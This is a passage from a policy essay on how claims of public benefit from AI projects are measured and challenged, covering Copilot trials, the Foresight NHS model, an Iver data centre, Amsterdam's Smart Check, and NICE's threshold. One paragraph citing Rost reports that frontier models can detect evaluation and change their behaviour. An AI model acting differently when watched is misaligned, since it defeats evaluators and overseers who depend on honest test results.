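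This is consistent, but it makes the audit easy to use selectively. A project with mostly green ratings and a red one for evidence of results could publicise the green ratings, and nobody would have to act on the red one. The auditors also depend heavily on people who work for the project. Most importantly, they judge whether a project's evidence of its benefit is convincing, but they don't produce that evidence. If nobody has measured what the project achieved, the auditors won't find out from four interviews. Züger and colleagues plan to add experiments on models and data, which would show how well a model works but not how much it helps anyone.

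### Comparing AI with a solution that doesn't use it

One question in the audit is whether the project's team considered "non-algorithmic options" for reaching the same goal and, if so, why it preferred AI. Züger and Asghari's requirements include the same demand, but a fair comparison needs care. A welfare agency that installs a fraud-detection model may also hire inspectors and tidy up its records. If it then catches more fraud, a comparison with the previous year would attribute the whole increase to AI. A fair test would give some offices the model and others an equal budget for inspectors.

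The Copilot evaluations compared Copilot with officials carrying on as before, not with the best thing a department could do without it. In the business department's diaries, the most common use was transcribing or summarising meetings, at about one use in six. A department could also save that time by holding fewer meetings. And all DWP staff now have the free version of Copilot, so the paid version needs to be better than the free one.

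AI sometimes does better than the alternatives. One official in the business department preferred Copilot to the accessibility software already available, and neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. UNICEF's project to find schools in satellite images also seems to have done better than its alternatives. Comparing projects like these with alternatives strengthens the case for them.

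The comparison should be limited to options that the deciding body could actually choose for the same money. Otherwise, developers can object that a critic could block any project by always asking for one more comparison. A bigger difficulty is that nobody may argue for the alternative. The makers of rival drugs have a commercial reason to point out a comparator that NICE has missed, but nobody makes money from an alternative such as holding fewer meetings. The assessors would have to propose that option themselves and pay for the evidence on it.

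### Which projects can be measured now

AI projects are easiest to measure when they have one job, a known group of users and a version that stays the same long enough to test. It also helps if someone can withhold the product from part of the group for a while. The X-ray program and a fraud-detection model both meet these conditions. An agency could test the fraud model by inspecting a random sample of households alongside the ones it flags, then comparing how much fraud inspectors find per hundred visits in each group and how many innocent people they disturb. A council could test a chatbot by randomly assigning residents to the chatbot or to staff, then checking the answers and counting how many people have to call back.

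Such tests would settle whether the product does what its supporters say, but people would still have to decide, based on their values, how many visits to innocent households are acceptable for each fraud that inspectors catch.

Departments could measure Copilot's benefit too, if they stopped asking people how much time they had saved. They could give licences to whole teams chosen at random and compare them with other teams for a year. They would measure the work completed, errors, waiting times and the cost of staff and licences, and decide beforehand which results would end the contract. This would be easiest in frontline work, such as processing benefit claims, where completed work can be counted, but DWP left frontline staff out of its trial. After the cross-government trial, a written statement to the UK Parliament listed "implementing benefits tracking" as a priority, so the government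 seems to accept that its survey wasn't enough.

Researchers can measure only some of the Blyth campus's effects. Anyone can check in a few years whether the site has 400 jobs and how much electricity it uses. But to find its wider benefit to the country, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. If the operator would have built the same campus in another British town, Blyth gains but the country may not. If it would have built abroad, British firms might still have rented the same computing power from there. Researchers could compare places that got a data centre with similar places that didn't, but only after the centres were built. The results would come too late to help a town decide about its first campus, though they could help with later ones.

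Nobody can currently measure the total benefit of a general-purpose model. Researchers can test particular uses, such as drafting medical notes or tutoring pupils, and enough good trials of the most common ones would show whether a developer's main claims are true. But each use has to be compared with its own alternative, and people keep finding new uses. For a single company's model, the alternative is often a rival's model. If the company withheld its model, many users would switch, so the benefit of that project is only the difference between the two models, even if AI as a whole is changing the economy.

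Trials of separate uses of AI would also produce results in different units, such as hours saved, exam marks gained and diagnoses missed. Outside health care there is no common unit like the quality-adjusted life year, so somebody would still have to decide how much an hour of an official's time is worth compared with a pupil's education.

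## Who can challenge a claim of public benefit, and what a challenge changes

People will sometimes misjudge how much an hour of an official's time is worth compared with a pupil's education, or measure that time wrongly. Outsiders can correct such mistakes only if the claim of benefit is contestable, meaning they can challenge it in a forum with the power to change the decision. Cohen and Suzor think that debates about AI governance have neglected contestability because companies and governments have concentrated on asking the public for its views.

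### Why deliberation is not enough

Cohen and Suzor draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. For Pettit, power is arbitrary when its holders don't have to consider the interests of the people they affect. Elections reduce arbitrary power but don't remove it, since a majority can overlook a threat that only a minority faces. Pettit therefore wants citizens to be able to challenge decisions that don't serve the public interest, through bodies such as courts and ombudsmen. He compares voters to writers and challengers to editors, whose objections a writer has to deal with but can sometimes reject.

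Deliberation has a different weakness. Agreement in a citizens' jury or a company's forum can hide that somebody was left out. Participants seldom know enough to speak for people who are absent, and with a general-purpose model nobody can list those people in advance, because new uses keep affecting new groups. The organiser also decides when the discussion ends, so a person whom the model harms a year later needs a way to reopen it. Cohen and Suzor add that powerful people are more responsive when they know that others can challenge them. They want rights of challenge alongside deliberation, and identify three things that challengers need.

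Challengers need to be able to organise, since few people have the time, money or expertise to take on a company alone. Most existing routes are for individual complaints, such as an appeal against the removal of a social media post. People who sue as a group often have to show how much harm each of them suffered. Campaigners therefore rely on personal contacts or scandal, and companies listen most to the groups that bring in revenue. Cohen and Suzor would give any group that met objective criteria a formal part in every stage, from writing the rules to enforcing them, without the need for an invitation. They also like the idea of data cooperatives, which would bargain with AI developers over the use of their members' data.

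One successful challenge was against "robodebt", an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients, often wrongly. People complained to the department and campaigned on social media, and a whistleblower went to the press. Class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission followed. It took all of these to expose the scheme's errors and illegality, which suggests that a single complaints line would have achieved little.

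Challengers also need power to be divided among several people or bodies, each independent enough to check the others. In the drug industry, for example, a production manager who wants to overrule a quality controller's bad finding may need the chief executive's signature. This requirement forces a conversation and makes it hard for the chief executive to claim ignorance later.

OpenAI's experience suggests that formally dividing power isn't enough. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. After staff threatened to resign and investors pressed for his return, he came back and most of the board left. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board never gave clear and persuasive reasons, so outsiders saw its decision as arbitrary. A board that can simply dismiss someone has little incentive to explain itself. Critics inside a company need protection too. Google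 dissolved an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned together after the company failed to consult them about Taser-carrying drones for schools.

The remaining requirement is independent information. If a company is the only source of facts about its system, nobody can dispute its account. Cohen and Suzor suggest auditors who sell the company nothing else, published audit reports, a public database of harmful incidents, and a right to request information from companies, as people already can from governments. A company could still keep some secrets, but the limits on secrecy would be public and open to challenge.

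### Justifying a system instead of explaining a decision

Even when citizens get plenty of information about an AI system, it may be the wrong information. In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, argues that the usual ways of explaining an AI system leave citizens poorly equipped to judge it. One of her examples is the software that officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use to score the risk that a child will suffer harm at home.

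One method of explanation would show a mother what she would have to change to get a lower score, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. With her child at stake, she would have little choice but to comply, though she still couldn't tell whether the advice made sense. The explanation would help her get what she wants, but it would also give the state more power over her life. Another method would disclose the model's inputs and how much each counted. Most parents couldn't interpret this, so they would depend on experts, who often work for the company that built the system.

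Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole by explaining in plain language what it is for, why it pursues one target instead of another, how well it meets that target, and which groups gain and lose. Legislators, journalists, protesters or people at a public hearing could then judge the explanation.

Her strongest example is the algorithm that replaced A-levels, England's school-leaving exams, when the government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic. It combined each school's past results with its students' rankings. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A list of the inputs would have shown that school size mattered. To judge whether it should have, the public also needed to know the government's aims. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the spread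 of grades close to that of past years. After protests, ministers replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' predictions. The head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant lost their jobs.

According to Pamuk, the algorithm had broken no law. The minister had authorised it, it followed fixed rules, and it didn't discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected characteristic. People were angry that the school system was once again favouring private schools. Pamuk thinks they were entitled to object on those grounds, because a system that hands out advantages and disadvantages is like a new budget, and whether a budget is fair is a political question. She therefore rejects Binns's proposal that officials should justify algorithms by principles no reasonable person could reject. She thinks it leaves citizens as passive recipients of justifications.

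The weakness of a political standard is that angry people don't have to compare the alternatives. Teachers' predictions were far more generous than the exam results of earlier years, but nobody protested on behalf of students from those years applying for the same university places. Pamuk also accepts that justification works only if somebody is listening and can impose a penalty. Allegheny County published its data and methods and paid for outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the software is biased against black or poor families. Pamuk finds that officials have never defended their choices in a forum that could reach those families.

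### Foresight and 57 million patients

Three recent disputes show what outsiders can achieve. The first began in May 2025, when researchers in London announced Foresight, an AI model that predicts what will happen next to a patient, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word. King's College London, which runs the project with University College London, said it "could transform patient care" by finding opportunities to intervene early.

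According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the researchers trained the model on records of about 57 million people. The records covered more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, between November 2018 and December 2023. Names had been removed, and neither the data nor the model could leave the NHS's secure computing environment. Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power without seeing the data or the model.

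Family doctors challenged the project, which used some of their records that NHS England had collected during the pandemic for Covid-19 purposes. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. The doctors said they hadn't known about this use of the data. They asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. At the start of June, NHS England paused the project while its own data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data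 to predict healthcare needs* (2025) is dated 7 May, so the doctors got the pause in about four weeks, without going to court.

Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, accepted that AI could benefit patients and ease doctors' workloads, but warned that a loss of patients' trust would undermine it (RCGP, 2025).

NHS England has an advisory group that reviews requests for data, and a panel of doctors is supposed to look at any request involving GP records. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, reports that neither body's minutes mention Foresight. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the research institute that arranged access, ran its own approval board, and members of the public had helped to review the project. After doctors asked questions, NHS England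 sent the institute's other pending projects to its advisory group, which at first declined to support most of them. The group later accepted eight after the researchers rewrote their applications, but warned that any results must serve Covid-19 purposes.

The campaigners also dispute a minister's description of the data as anonymised. A woman who has given birth three times is probably the only person in the data who gave birth on those three dates. Anyone who knew the dates could find the rest of her medical history.

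The ICO's report on its Foresight investigation doesn't appear to be public, so it is hard to find out what the regulator concluded. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO found the project had not followed NHS England's rules, held that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when somebody asked for it.

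Foresight was still on hold after its researchers published a preprint about it in August 2026. By then the government had authorised the reuse of the pandemic GP data for other purposes. The doctors had won the pause by citing a restriction that ministers later lifted, so a similar project might not face the same objection today.

The preprint also weakened the original claim of benefit. As medConfidential quotes it, the researchers had trained several versions of the model and run initial tests, but had not asked to export any results from the secure environment when the pause began. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential asks what two cabinet ministers had then based their praise on. The group is a fierce critic of HDR UK, and its guesses about people's motives deserve caution, but this question is a good one. The universities did call Foresight a pilot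 and wrote of what it "could" do, but NHS England's page goes further, describing it as a project that "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

No one had to answer the question because there was no institution to ask. The pause also stopped the tests that might have provided an answer.

### A data centre in Iver

The second dispute concerns a data centre on a former landfill site in Iver, a Buckinghamshire village. The site is in the green belt, the protected countryside around London. The developer, Greystoke, argued that the project met a national need, much as supporters of the Blyth campus did. The council refused permission, and Greystoke appealed. Ministers took over the decision and approved the project in July 2025, judging that its benefits outweighed the harm.

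Under English planning law, a developer who is refused permission can appeal and have the whole case heard again. Neighbours who object to an approval can only ask a court to decide whether it was lawful, and they have six weeks to do so.

Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the approval. They argued that because the building would use so much electricity, ministers should have required an environmental impact assessment, a formal study of a project's likely effects, before approving it. The groups had good information because ministers have to publish their reasons in such cases. In January 2026, about six months after the approval, the government conceded that it had made a legal error and that the permission should not stand. It had decided that no assessment was necessary because of measures to limit the harm, but hadn't made sure that the developer would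 have to carry them out.

The groups never had to show that Britain could do without the data centre, and the government's concession was not about whether it could. When a court quashes a permission of this kind, the appeal normally goes back to ministers, who can approve the same building again once they have corrected the mistake.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's city government wanted to use an algorithm called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The city claimed the system would catch more mistakes, lead to fewer investigations of honest people and be less biased than its officials. After the 2020 court ruling against SyRI, the city took unusual care, consulting outside experts and testing the system for bias before using it. Smart Check considered 15 characteristics of an applicant, excluding nationality and gender.

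The Participation Council, through which benefit recipients and their advocates advise the city, opposed the project from early on. Its members objected that the project treated people who needed help as suspects, and they doubted that technical adjustments would change that. The city listened but carried on, as it was entitled to do, because the council can only advise.

Tests on old cases had shown that the first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers corrected this by changing the weight of different cases in the training data. In 2023 the city tried the corrected version on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. This time the system wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than officials did, without being any better at choosing the right ones. That November,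 after the city had spent about €500,000, the alderman in charge of welfare ended the project.

Amsterdam then let journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examine the system and its results, which is why outsiders know so much about the failure. Few governments would have allowed this, and without that access other cities could not learn from the pilot.

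### Procedure, consent and benefit

The four conditions of accountability for reasonableness give a rough way to compare how the three decisions were open to challenge.

| Condition | Foresight | Iver | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Poor: the reasons for approval and the regulator's report aren't public | Good: ministers published their decision and reasons | Good: the city opened the system and its results to outsiders |
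| Relevance | Unclear, since the reasons are unknown | Partial: ministers weighed need against harm without properly securing the measures that limited the harm | Good: the city judged error, bias and results |
| Revision and appeals | Partial: doctors got a pause, but patients had no set route | Partial: objectors could challenge only the lawfulness of the approval | Partial: the clients' council could object, but only the city could reopen the decision |
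| Enforcement | Weak: NHS England paused and reviewed its own project | Strong: a court could cancel the permission | Weak: nothing obliged the city to act on the pilot |

The ratings involve some judgement, but no case rates well on every measure. Iver had the strongest enforcement but the narrowest grounds for objecting. Amsterdam considered the widest range of reasons, but it acted voluntarily.

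In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that people may reject an AI system that works well if they don't recognise anyone's right to impose it. He says they need, among other things, a credible "second look", with a challenge that ordinary people can bring, an impartial reviewer, and a remedy that repairs the rule as well as the individual result. Foresight's first reviewer was an employee of NHS England, and Amsterdam's reviewer was the city itself. The court in the Iver case was impartial, but ordinary residents would have struggled to bring the case without a campaign group and its lawyers.

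Of the three projects, only Smart Check had its claimed benefit tested. The city, rather than the challengers, ran the test by comparing the algorithm with its own officials. The clients' council may have made the city more careful, but it objected on principle and would presumably have opposed a version that worked. The doctors asked whether NHS England had permission to use the records, and the campaigners in Iver asked whether ministers had followed the law on environmental assessment.

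Lawyers and professional bodies choose arguments that can win, and the law gives them grounds such as consent, procedure and discrimination. They can seldom challenge a project on the ground that it will do less good than its supporters claim. The evidence for that argument is also usually missing or held by the developer, and courts are poorly placed to evaluate it. Judges defer to ministers on whether a development is needed, much as they defer to NICE's committees on medicine.

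Procedural challenges can still help test a benefit indirectly. An environmental assessment of the Iver site would give residents figures for its energy use, which they could compare with the promised gains. If Foresight had gone to the advisory group before training began, the researchers would have had to explain what the model was for and why it needed every patient's records. But a procedural challenge works only if somebody has broken a rule.

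A more direct approach would be to make developers and ministries publish their evidence when they rely on a public benefit to get planning permission, public money or an exception to data protection rules. They would also have to publish the alternative they compared. Outsiders could then ask for a review if the evidence was missing or if later results fell well short. A body that can judge evidence would do the review, since a court could only decide whether that body had judged it fairly. The body could also release its working model, as NICE does, so that a resident of Iver could test the figures for a data centre.

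### The case against wide rights of challenge

Any right to challenge a project can delay a good one. If Foresight could have identified people at risk of a heart attack, the pause may have harmed some patients, who will never know that it did. The people who brought the challenge bear none of that harm. A company facing several rounds of objections may also build in another country, where local people have fewer rights.

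The harm from delaying a project depends on how good the project is, which is the point in dispute. Amsterdam lost nothing by delaying Smart Check's full launch, because the pilot showed that the launch would have been a mistake. Reviewers can also limit the harm by restricting a project instead of stopping it completely. An independent team could have finished evaluating Foresight inside the secure environment and released only overall results, while the doctors maintained their objections to wider use. That would have been wrong if the use of the records was unlawful from the start, but NHS England could have asked the regulator about that first.

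Much of the delay in these cases also came from steps that officials had skipped. Neither the advisory group's review nor the environmental assessment would have been quick, but both are less disruptive before a project starts than after a scandal. Deadlines help too. English planning challenges must be brought within six weeks, so a developer soon knows whether it faces one, and a judge has to agree that the case is arguable before it goes ahead. Nobody has set a date for deciding what happens to Foresight. Abiri wants reviewers to publish their timetables.

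Cost is a harder objection, because a right to challenge is of little use to people who can't afford it, and paying for everyone's challenges would take money from services. Disclosure also burdens developers, especially small firms. Cohen and Suzor accept that the right amount of contestability varies with the system and its use. A tool that books meeting rooms needs only a complaints address, but the cost of a proper hearing is reasonable for a model that reads a whole country's medical records or a building that will use a town's spare electricity for decades.

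Critics also worry about who uses such rights. Cohen and Suzor cite Yu-Shan Tseng's study of two admired experiments in online democracy, Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, which found that "highly networked citizens" had learned to exploit the rules. Homeowners who don't want a new building in their view may fight harder than the thousands of people who would each gain a little from it. Even the doctors who challenged Foresight faced this suspicion. One reader commenting on Pulse's report, where only GPs can comment, called them "Monopolists trying to protect their monopoly".

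Doctors have an interest in controlling patients' records, but they also have legal duties as keepers of those records, and their question was fair whatever their motives. It is safer to judge an objection by its content than by who makes it. Cohen and Suzor reply that organised groups will find a way to exert influence anyway, and that informal routes only hide that influence. A formal route can require a group to disclose its funders and members, and can use published criteria to turn away vexatious challengers. Greystoke also used a right of challenge when it appealed against Buckinghamshire's refusal. Companies are well-organised minorities too, and planning law already serves them better than it serves their neighbours.

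A right of challenge doesn't give the challenger a veto. In Pettit's analogy, an editor can send a text back but can't stop the author from publishing a better version. Ministers may still approve the Iver data centre, and the researchers could still submit Foresight to the advisory group.

The most serious problem is probably that the people with the most to lose are often the worst organised. Doctors had a union and a royal college, and Iver had two campaign groups with lawyers. Amsterdam's benefit recipients were an exception, because they had a standing council that existed before the algorithm and could object before the city switched it on. Such a council costs little compared with a failed project. Without one, claimants would have to learn that an algorithm had scored them, find each other, and raise money for a lawyer, possibly within weeks.

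## Could any outside body judge the largest AI developers?

Amsterdam's benefit recipients had a council because the city pays their benefits and has reason to hear from them. A company that trains a general-purpose model has customers in most countries and no such tie to any of them. An outside body judging whether the company's work benefits the public would first have to decide which public it meant. It would also have to resist pressure from governments that want the company to succeed, obtain information the company would rather keep private, and finish before a newer model made its verdict useless.

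### How ministers took control of NICE's threshold

NICE has long told large companies when their products cost too much. For more than 20 years it judged value against a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, and the UK government confirms that only NICE's board could change that range. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 because of a trade deal.

Britain and the United States announced the deal on 1 December 2025. *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), from the US trade representative's office, sets out the terms. Britain promised to pay 25% more for new medicines, to double its spending on them to 0.6% of GDP by 2036, and to raise NICE's cost-effectiveness range. The United States promised not to put tariffs on British medicines before 19 January 2029, as long as the main British drug companies keep to separate agreements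 with Washington. Ministers from both countries, or their deputies, will review progress every year.

The British government lacked the power to change NICE's range, so it held a five-week consultation on giving itself that power. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses. Of these, 76% opposed letting NICE change its procedures without consultation when ministers alter the threshold. A smaller majority, 57%, disagreed that the new power should cover only the threshold. Many of them wanted ministers to have no such power, while businesses often wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. The government went ahead and says the new rules took effect on 24 March 2026.

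The government argued that elected politicians should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and it left NICE in charge of its other methods. This is a serious argument because the threshold depends partly on values. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, agrees in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* that ministers arguably should set the figure, but wants them to consult independent experts. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, also accepted in a NICE statement (2025) that the government decides how much to spend on health.

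But the new figure came out of a tariff negotiation, and the government has not published its assessment of what the deal will cost. pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026) reports that the chairs of six parliamentary committees have asked the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, to investigate. Outsiders have had to make their own estimates. *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026) calculates that the deal will take £44.7 billion from other NHS care in England by 2036 and lead to about 229,000 extra deaths, assuming that Britain meets its spending targets and the NHS gets no extra money to pay for them. The drug industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher range, according to *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds,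 manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026). Neither estimate is the net effect, because the first covers only what other patients would lose and the second only the patients who would gain.

NICE's committees still judge each drug, and the new power doesn't let ministers tell them to approve a particular one. The pressure instead affected the standard they apply. A British or European body that judged AI companies would be at least as exposed to such pressure, because most of the largest developers are American. If its verdicts reduced those companies' sales, its standards could easily come up in the next round of trade talks.

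### Ways around a judge

Politicians can also leave a judge's verdicts in place and pay for the rejected product from another budget. In 2010 the British government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that NICE had turned down or not yet assessed. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015), the fund had cost £968 million and approved 74,380 patients by March 2015. It overspent its budget for the last year of that period by 48%. The report also found that 51% of the fund's patients between April 2013 and March 2015 received drugs that NICE had appraised and not recommended.

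A committee of MPs concluded in 2016 that the Cancer Drugs Fund had "cut across, rather than complemented" NICE's work, and that the health department couldn't show whether the Fund had extended anyone's life, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS England has not managed Cancer Drug Fund properly, MPs say* (2016). Aggarwal and colleagues found that most of the uses the Fund approved rested on studies showing little or no gain in survival, according to *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs*. The government gave the funding decisions back to NICE in 2016, as *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* explains. The Fund now pays for new cancer drugs that look promising while companies collect more evidence.

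The episode also suggests that a verdict can be useful even when politicians ignore it. The auditors could not have counted the patients who got rejected drugs if NICE had not published its rejections.

The US Congress went further and closed its adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it had created in 1972 to report on the likely effects of new technologies. The OTA could not approve or ban anything. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. After Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections, Congress ended the OTA's funding of roughly $22 million a year, and the office closed in September 1995. Supporters of the closure argued that Congress should cut its own staff before cutting other people's, that other agencies could do the work,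 and that the reports often came too late to help with legislation.

The OTA's balanced board didn't save it, because the majority in Congress controlled its budget. An AI assessor that depended on an annual grant would have the same weakness. A levy on AI companies, fixed in law for several years, would be harder to cut but would give the companies a reason to lobby about it. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it.

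### What a judge could see

NICE gets confidential data from drug companies mainly because the NHS doesn't normally pay for a new drug without NICE's recommendation, so a company that refuses to share its evidence loses a large customer. In return, NICE protects the company's secrets, even when it lets rivals test the economic model. But The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* points out that much of NICE's decision-making is confidential, as are the NHS's price deals with drug companies. As a result, the public often can't learn the price on which a recommendation depends.

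An AI developer has much less reason to cooperate, because it can sell its model to millions of people whatever an assessor thinks of it. The assessor could still buy access like any other customer, run trials in schools and hospitals, survey users, and look up the planning and energy records of data centres. This would be enough to judge many claims of benefit, because a model's benefits appear where people use it.

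The assessor would learn little about unreleased models or internal test results, and would lack the company's records of what people use the model for. It might find that an AI tutor raises exam marks in one city without knowing whether tutoring accounts for a tenth of the model's use or a thousandth. Usage records are probably the most valuable thing a developer could share with somebody judging its benefits, and it could share them as totals to protect users' privacy.

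Even full access might not be enough to judge the most capable models. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and argues that the kind of secrecy changes as models become more capable. COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, is hard to check only because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. If a court ordered the company to disclose the method, a competent statistician could assess it. But recent frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, which would still be a problem for an inspector with the model's code and training records.

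Rost offers this as a hypothesis. One person rated all six cases. The arrangements covering the most capable models also include the weakest, such as companies' voluntary commitments, so it is unclear whether the models' abilities or the weak rules cause the problem. Trials in everyday use should be less affected than laboratory tests, because a pupil's request for help with fractions contains few signs that anyone is measuring the result.

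### Nineteen weeks

When NICE refuses a drug, the fixed periods for comments, the company's submission and appeals total 19 weeks. The independent critique and the committee's meetings add to that. In July 2026 the government announced pilots that could bring some medicines to patients months earlier, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (2026).

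An assessor who had started this 19-week timetable on 26 June 2026, when OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, would have finished in early November, after OpenAI had released GPT-6. Leading developers now release new versions every few months, and sometimes every few weeks, so a full appraisal of each one would nearly always describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

A review can be quicker if it covers a narrower question. The American review of new models takes up to 30 days, but it covers dangerous hacking ability, which evaluators can test in a laboratory. Thirty days is too short to find out whether an AI tutor improves pupils' exam results, because the pupils won't have sat the exam yet.

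An assessor could judge a lasting use of AI, such as tutoring in secondary schools, instead of fully assessing every new model version. It would run a long trial with the current model and give each later version a short test to check that it was no worse. Since a good test score doesn't guarantee a real benefit, the assessor would also need to repeat the long trial from time to time.

Speed matters less for decisions with lasting effects. A data centre will stand for decades and a ministry may sign a contract for several years, so nineteen weeks is a short time to spend deciding on either.

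### Which public

NICE makes decisions for a clearly defined public, the patients of one health service. But even in health care, the people who decide and the people who pay can differ. Cross and colleagues point out that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were not party to the medicines deal but will pay at least £9.9 billion of its cost by 2036.

The mismatch between the public an assessor represents and the people a project affects is much greater for a general-purpose model. A company in California may train it in Texas and sell it in Kenya, where it might help nurses or put call-centre workers out of a job. An American assessor could approve the model because it benefits Americans, while a Kenyan one could reject it on the same evidence because it harms Kenyans, and both could be right about their own public.

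In 2024 a group of researchers and campaigners proposed ways for ordinary people around the world to deliberate about AI together. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, lists five options:

- Deliberative review. Regional panels of citizens meet before international summits or scientific reports, and delegates present their views.
- Global assembly. Organisers choose members by lot from across the world, while communities hold their own assemblies alongside.
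- Distributed dialogue. Partners in many countries run local discussions on a common plan, and a global report combines the findings.
- Collective intelligence. Large numbers of people take part through online platforms, which supply views to companies and policymakers.
- A commissioning body. A group of experts gets a budget to pay existing citizens' forums to consider AI. For example, a standing climate assembly could look at AI's environmental impact.

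All five would produce advice. The commissioning body seems the most useful for judging a particular project, because it could ask an existing forum about one company's claim while the claim was still in the news. A global assembly has the best claim to speak for everyone, but its membership would not reflect which countries have power over the developers. If 100 members matched the world's population, about 17 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The American government has authority over most of the largest developers and would not have to follow the assembly's advice.

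Governments may yet create stronger outside checks on AI developers. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also argued that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

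The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks. The comparison is good, but regulators earned that trust by using national powers to ground aircraft or refuse drugs. A UN framework would depend on the United States and China using such powers on their own companies.

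Guterres's proposal is also about risk, so a body built to his plan would not have to ask whether a model is worth having. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, who hosted the summit, came closer to that question when she said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. In a country without such chips, whether a model serves the public depends partly on whether people there can use it.

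### The case for having no judge

Any judge who can refuse or delay a product will sometimes withhold a good one. NICE rejected the breast cancer drug Enhertu in 2024 because of its cost, then approved it in September 2026 after a new commercial agreement and the rise in the threshold. IBTimes UK's *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago After Trump Deal* (2026) reports that about 1,000 women a year are eligible, so perhaps 2,000 missed out on routine NHS treatment with the drug in between. NICE can answer that the money treated other patients instead, but a body that delays a privately funded AI model can't give that answer.

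Opponents of an outside judge also argue that rivals abroad will carry on regardless. A country that delays its own developers may lose the industry, while its citizens use a foreign model that no one has judged. AI executives disagree about the pace of development. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

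One objection is that delaying a model harms users, and the other is that it helps competitors. These objections partly undermine each other. If a rival's model is nearly as good, users lose little when a judge delays one company's model for a few months. If no rival has anything close, users lose more, but a competitor is less likely to take the market immediately. The objections are strongest together over several years, when repeated delays could let foreign companies catch up. That is a reason for countries to agree on a common process, as Guterres proposes, although he offers no way to make a reluctant country join.

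A deeper objection, described in *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014), is that making decision-makers answer to the public can produce worse decisions. Voters usually know less than officials about a policy's effects and are unsure which officials are competent. An official who wants to keep her job therefore has a reason to do what voters expect of a good official, even when she knows something else would serve them better.

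A simple calculation shows how this could happen with AI projects. Suppose voters believe, correctly, that only 30% of proposed projects are worth approving. Half of ministers are competent and always decide correctly, and the other half toss a coin. Voters see the decision but never learn how the project turned out.

Of 100 ministers who each decide on one project, 50 are competent and 50 toss a coin. The competent ministers approve 15 projects and refuse 35, while the coin-tossers approve 25 and refuse 25. Competent ministers make up about 38% of those who approve a project (15 of 40) and 58% of those who refuse one (35 of 60). A competent minister who knows her project is good will therefore look less competent if she approves it than if she refuses it.

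Gersen and Stephenson call this pandering and identify four other distortions. Officials may take a bold risk to look competent, stick to a failing policy to avoid admitting a mistake, or treat an unpopular group more harshly, or a sympathetic group more generously, than the public would want. The Cancer Drugs Fund may be an example of the last, since cancer patients whom the health service has refused a drug attract a lot of sympathy.

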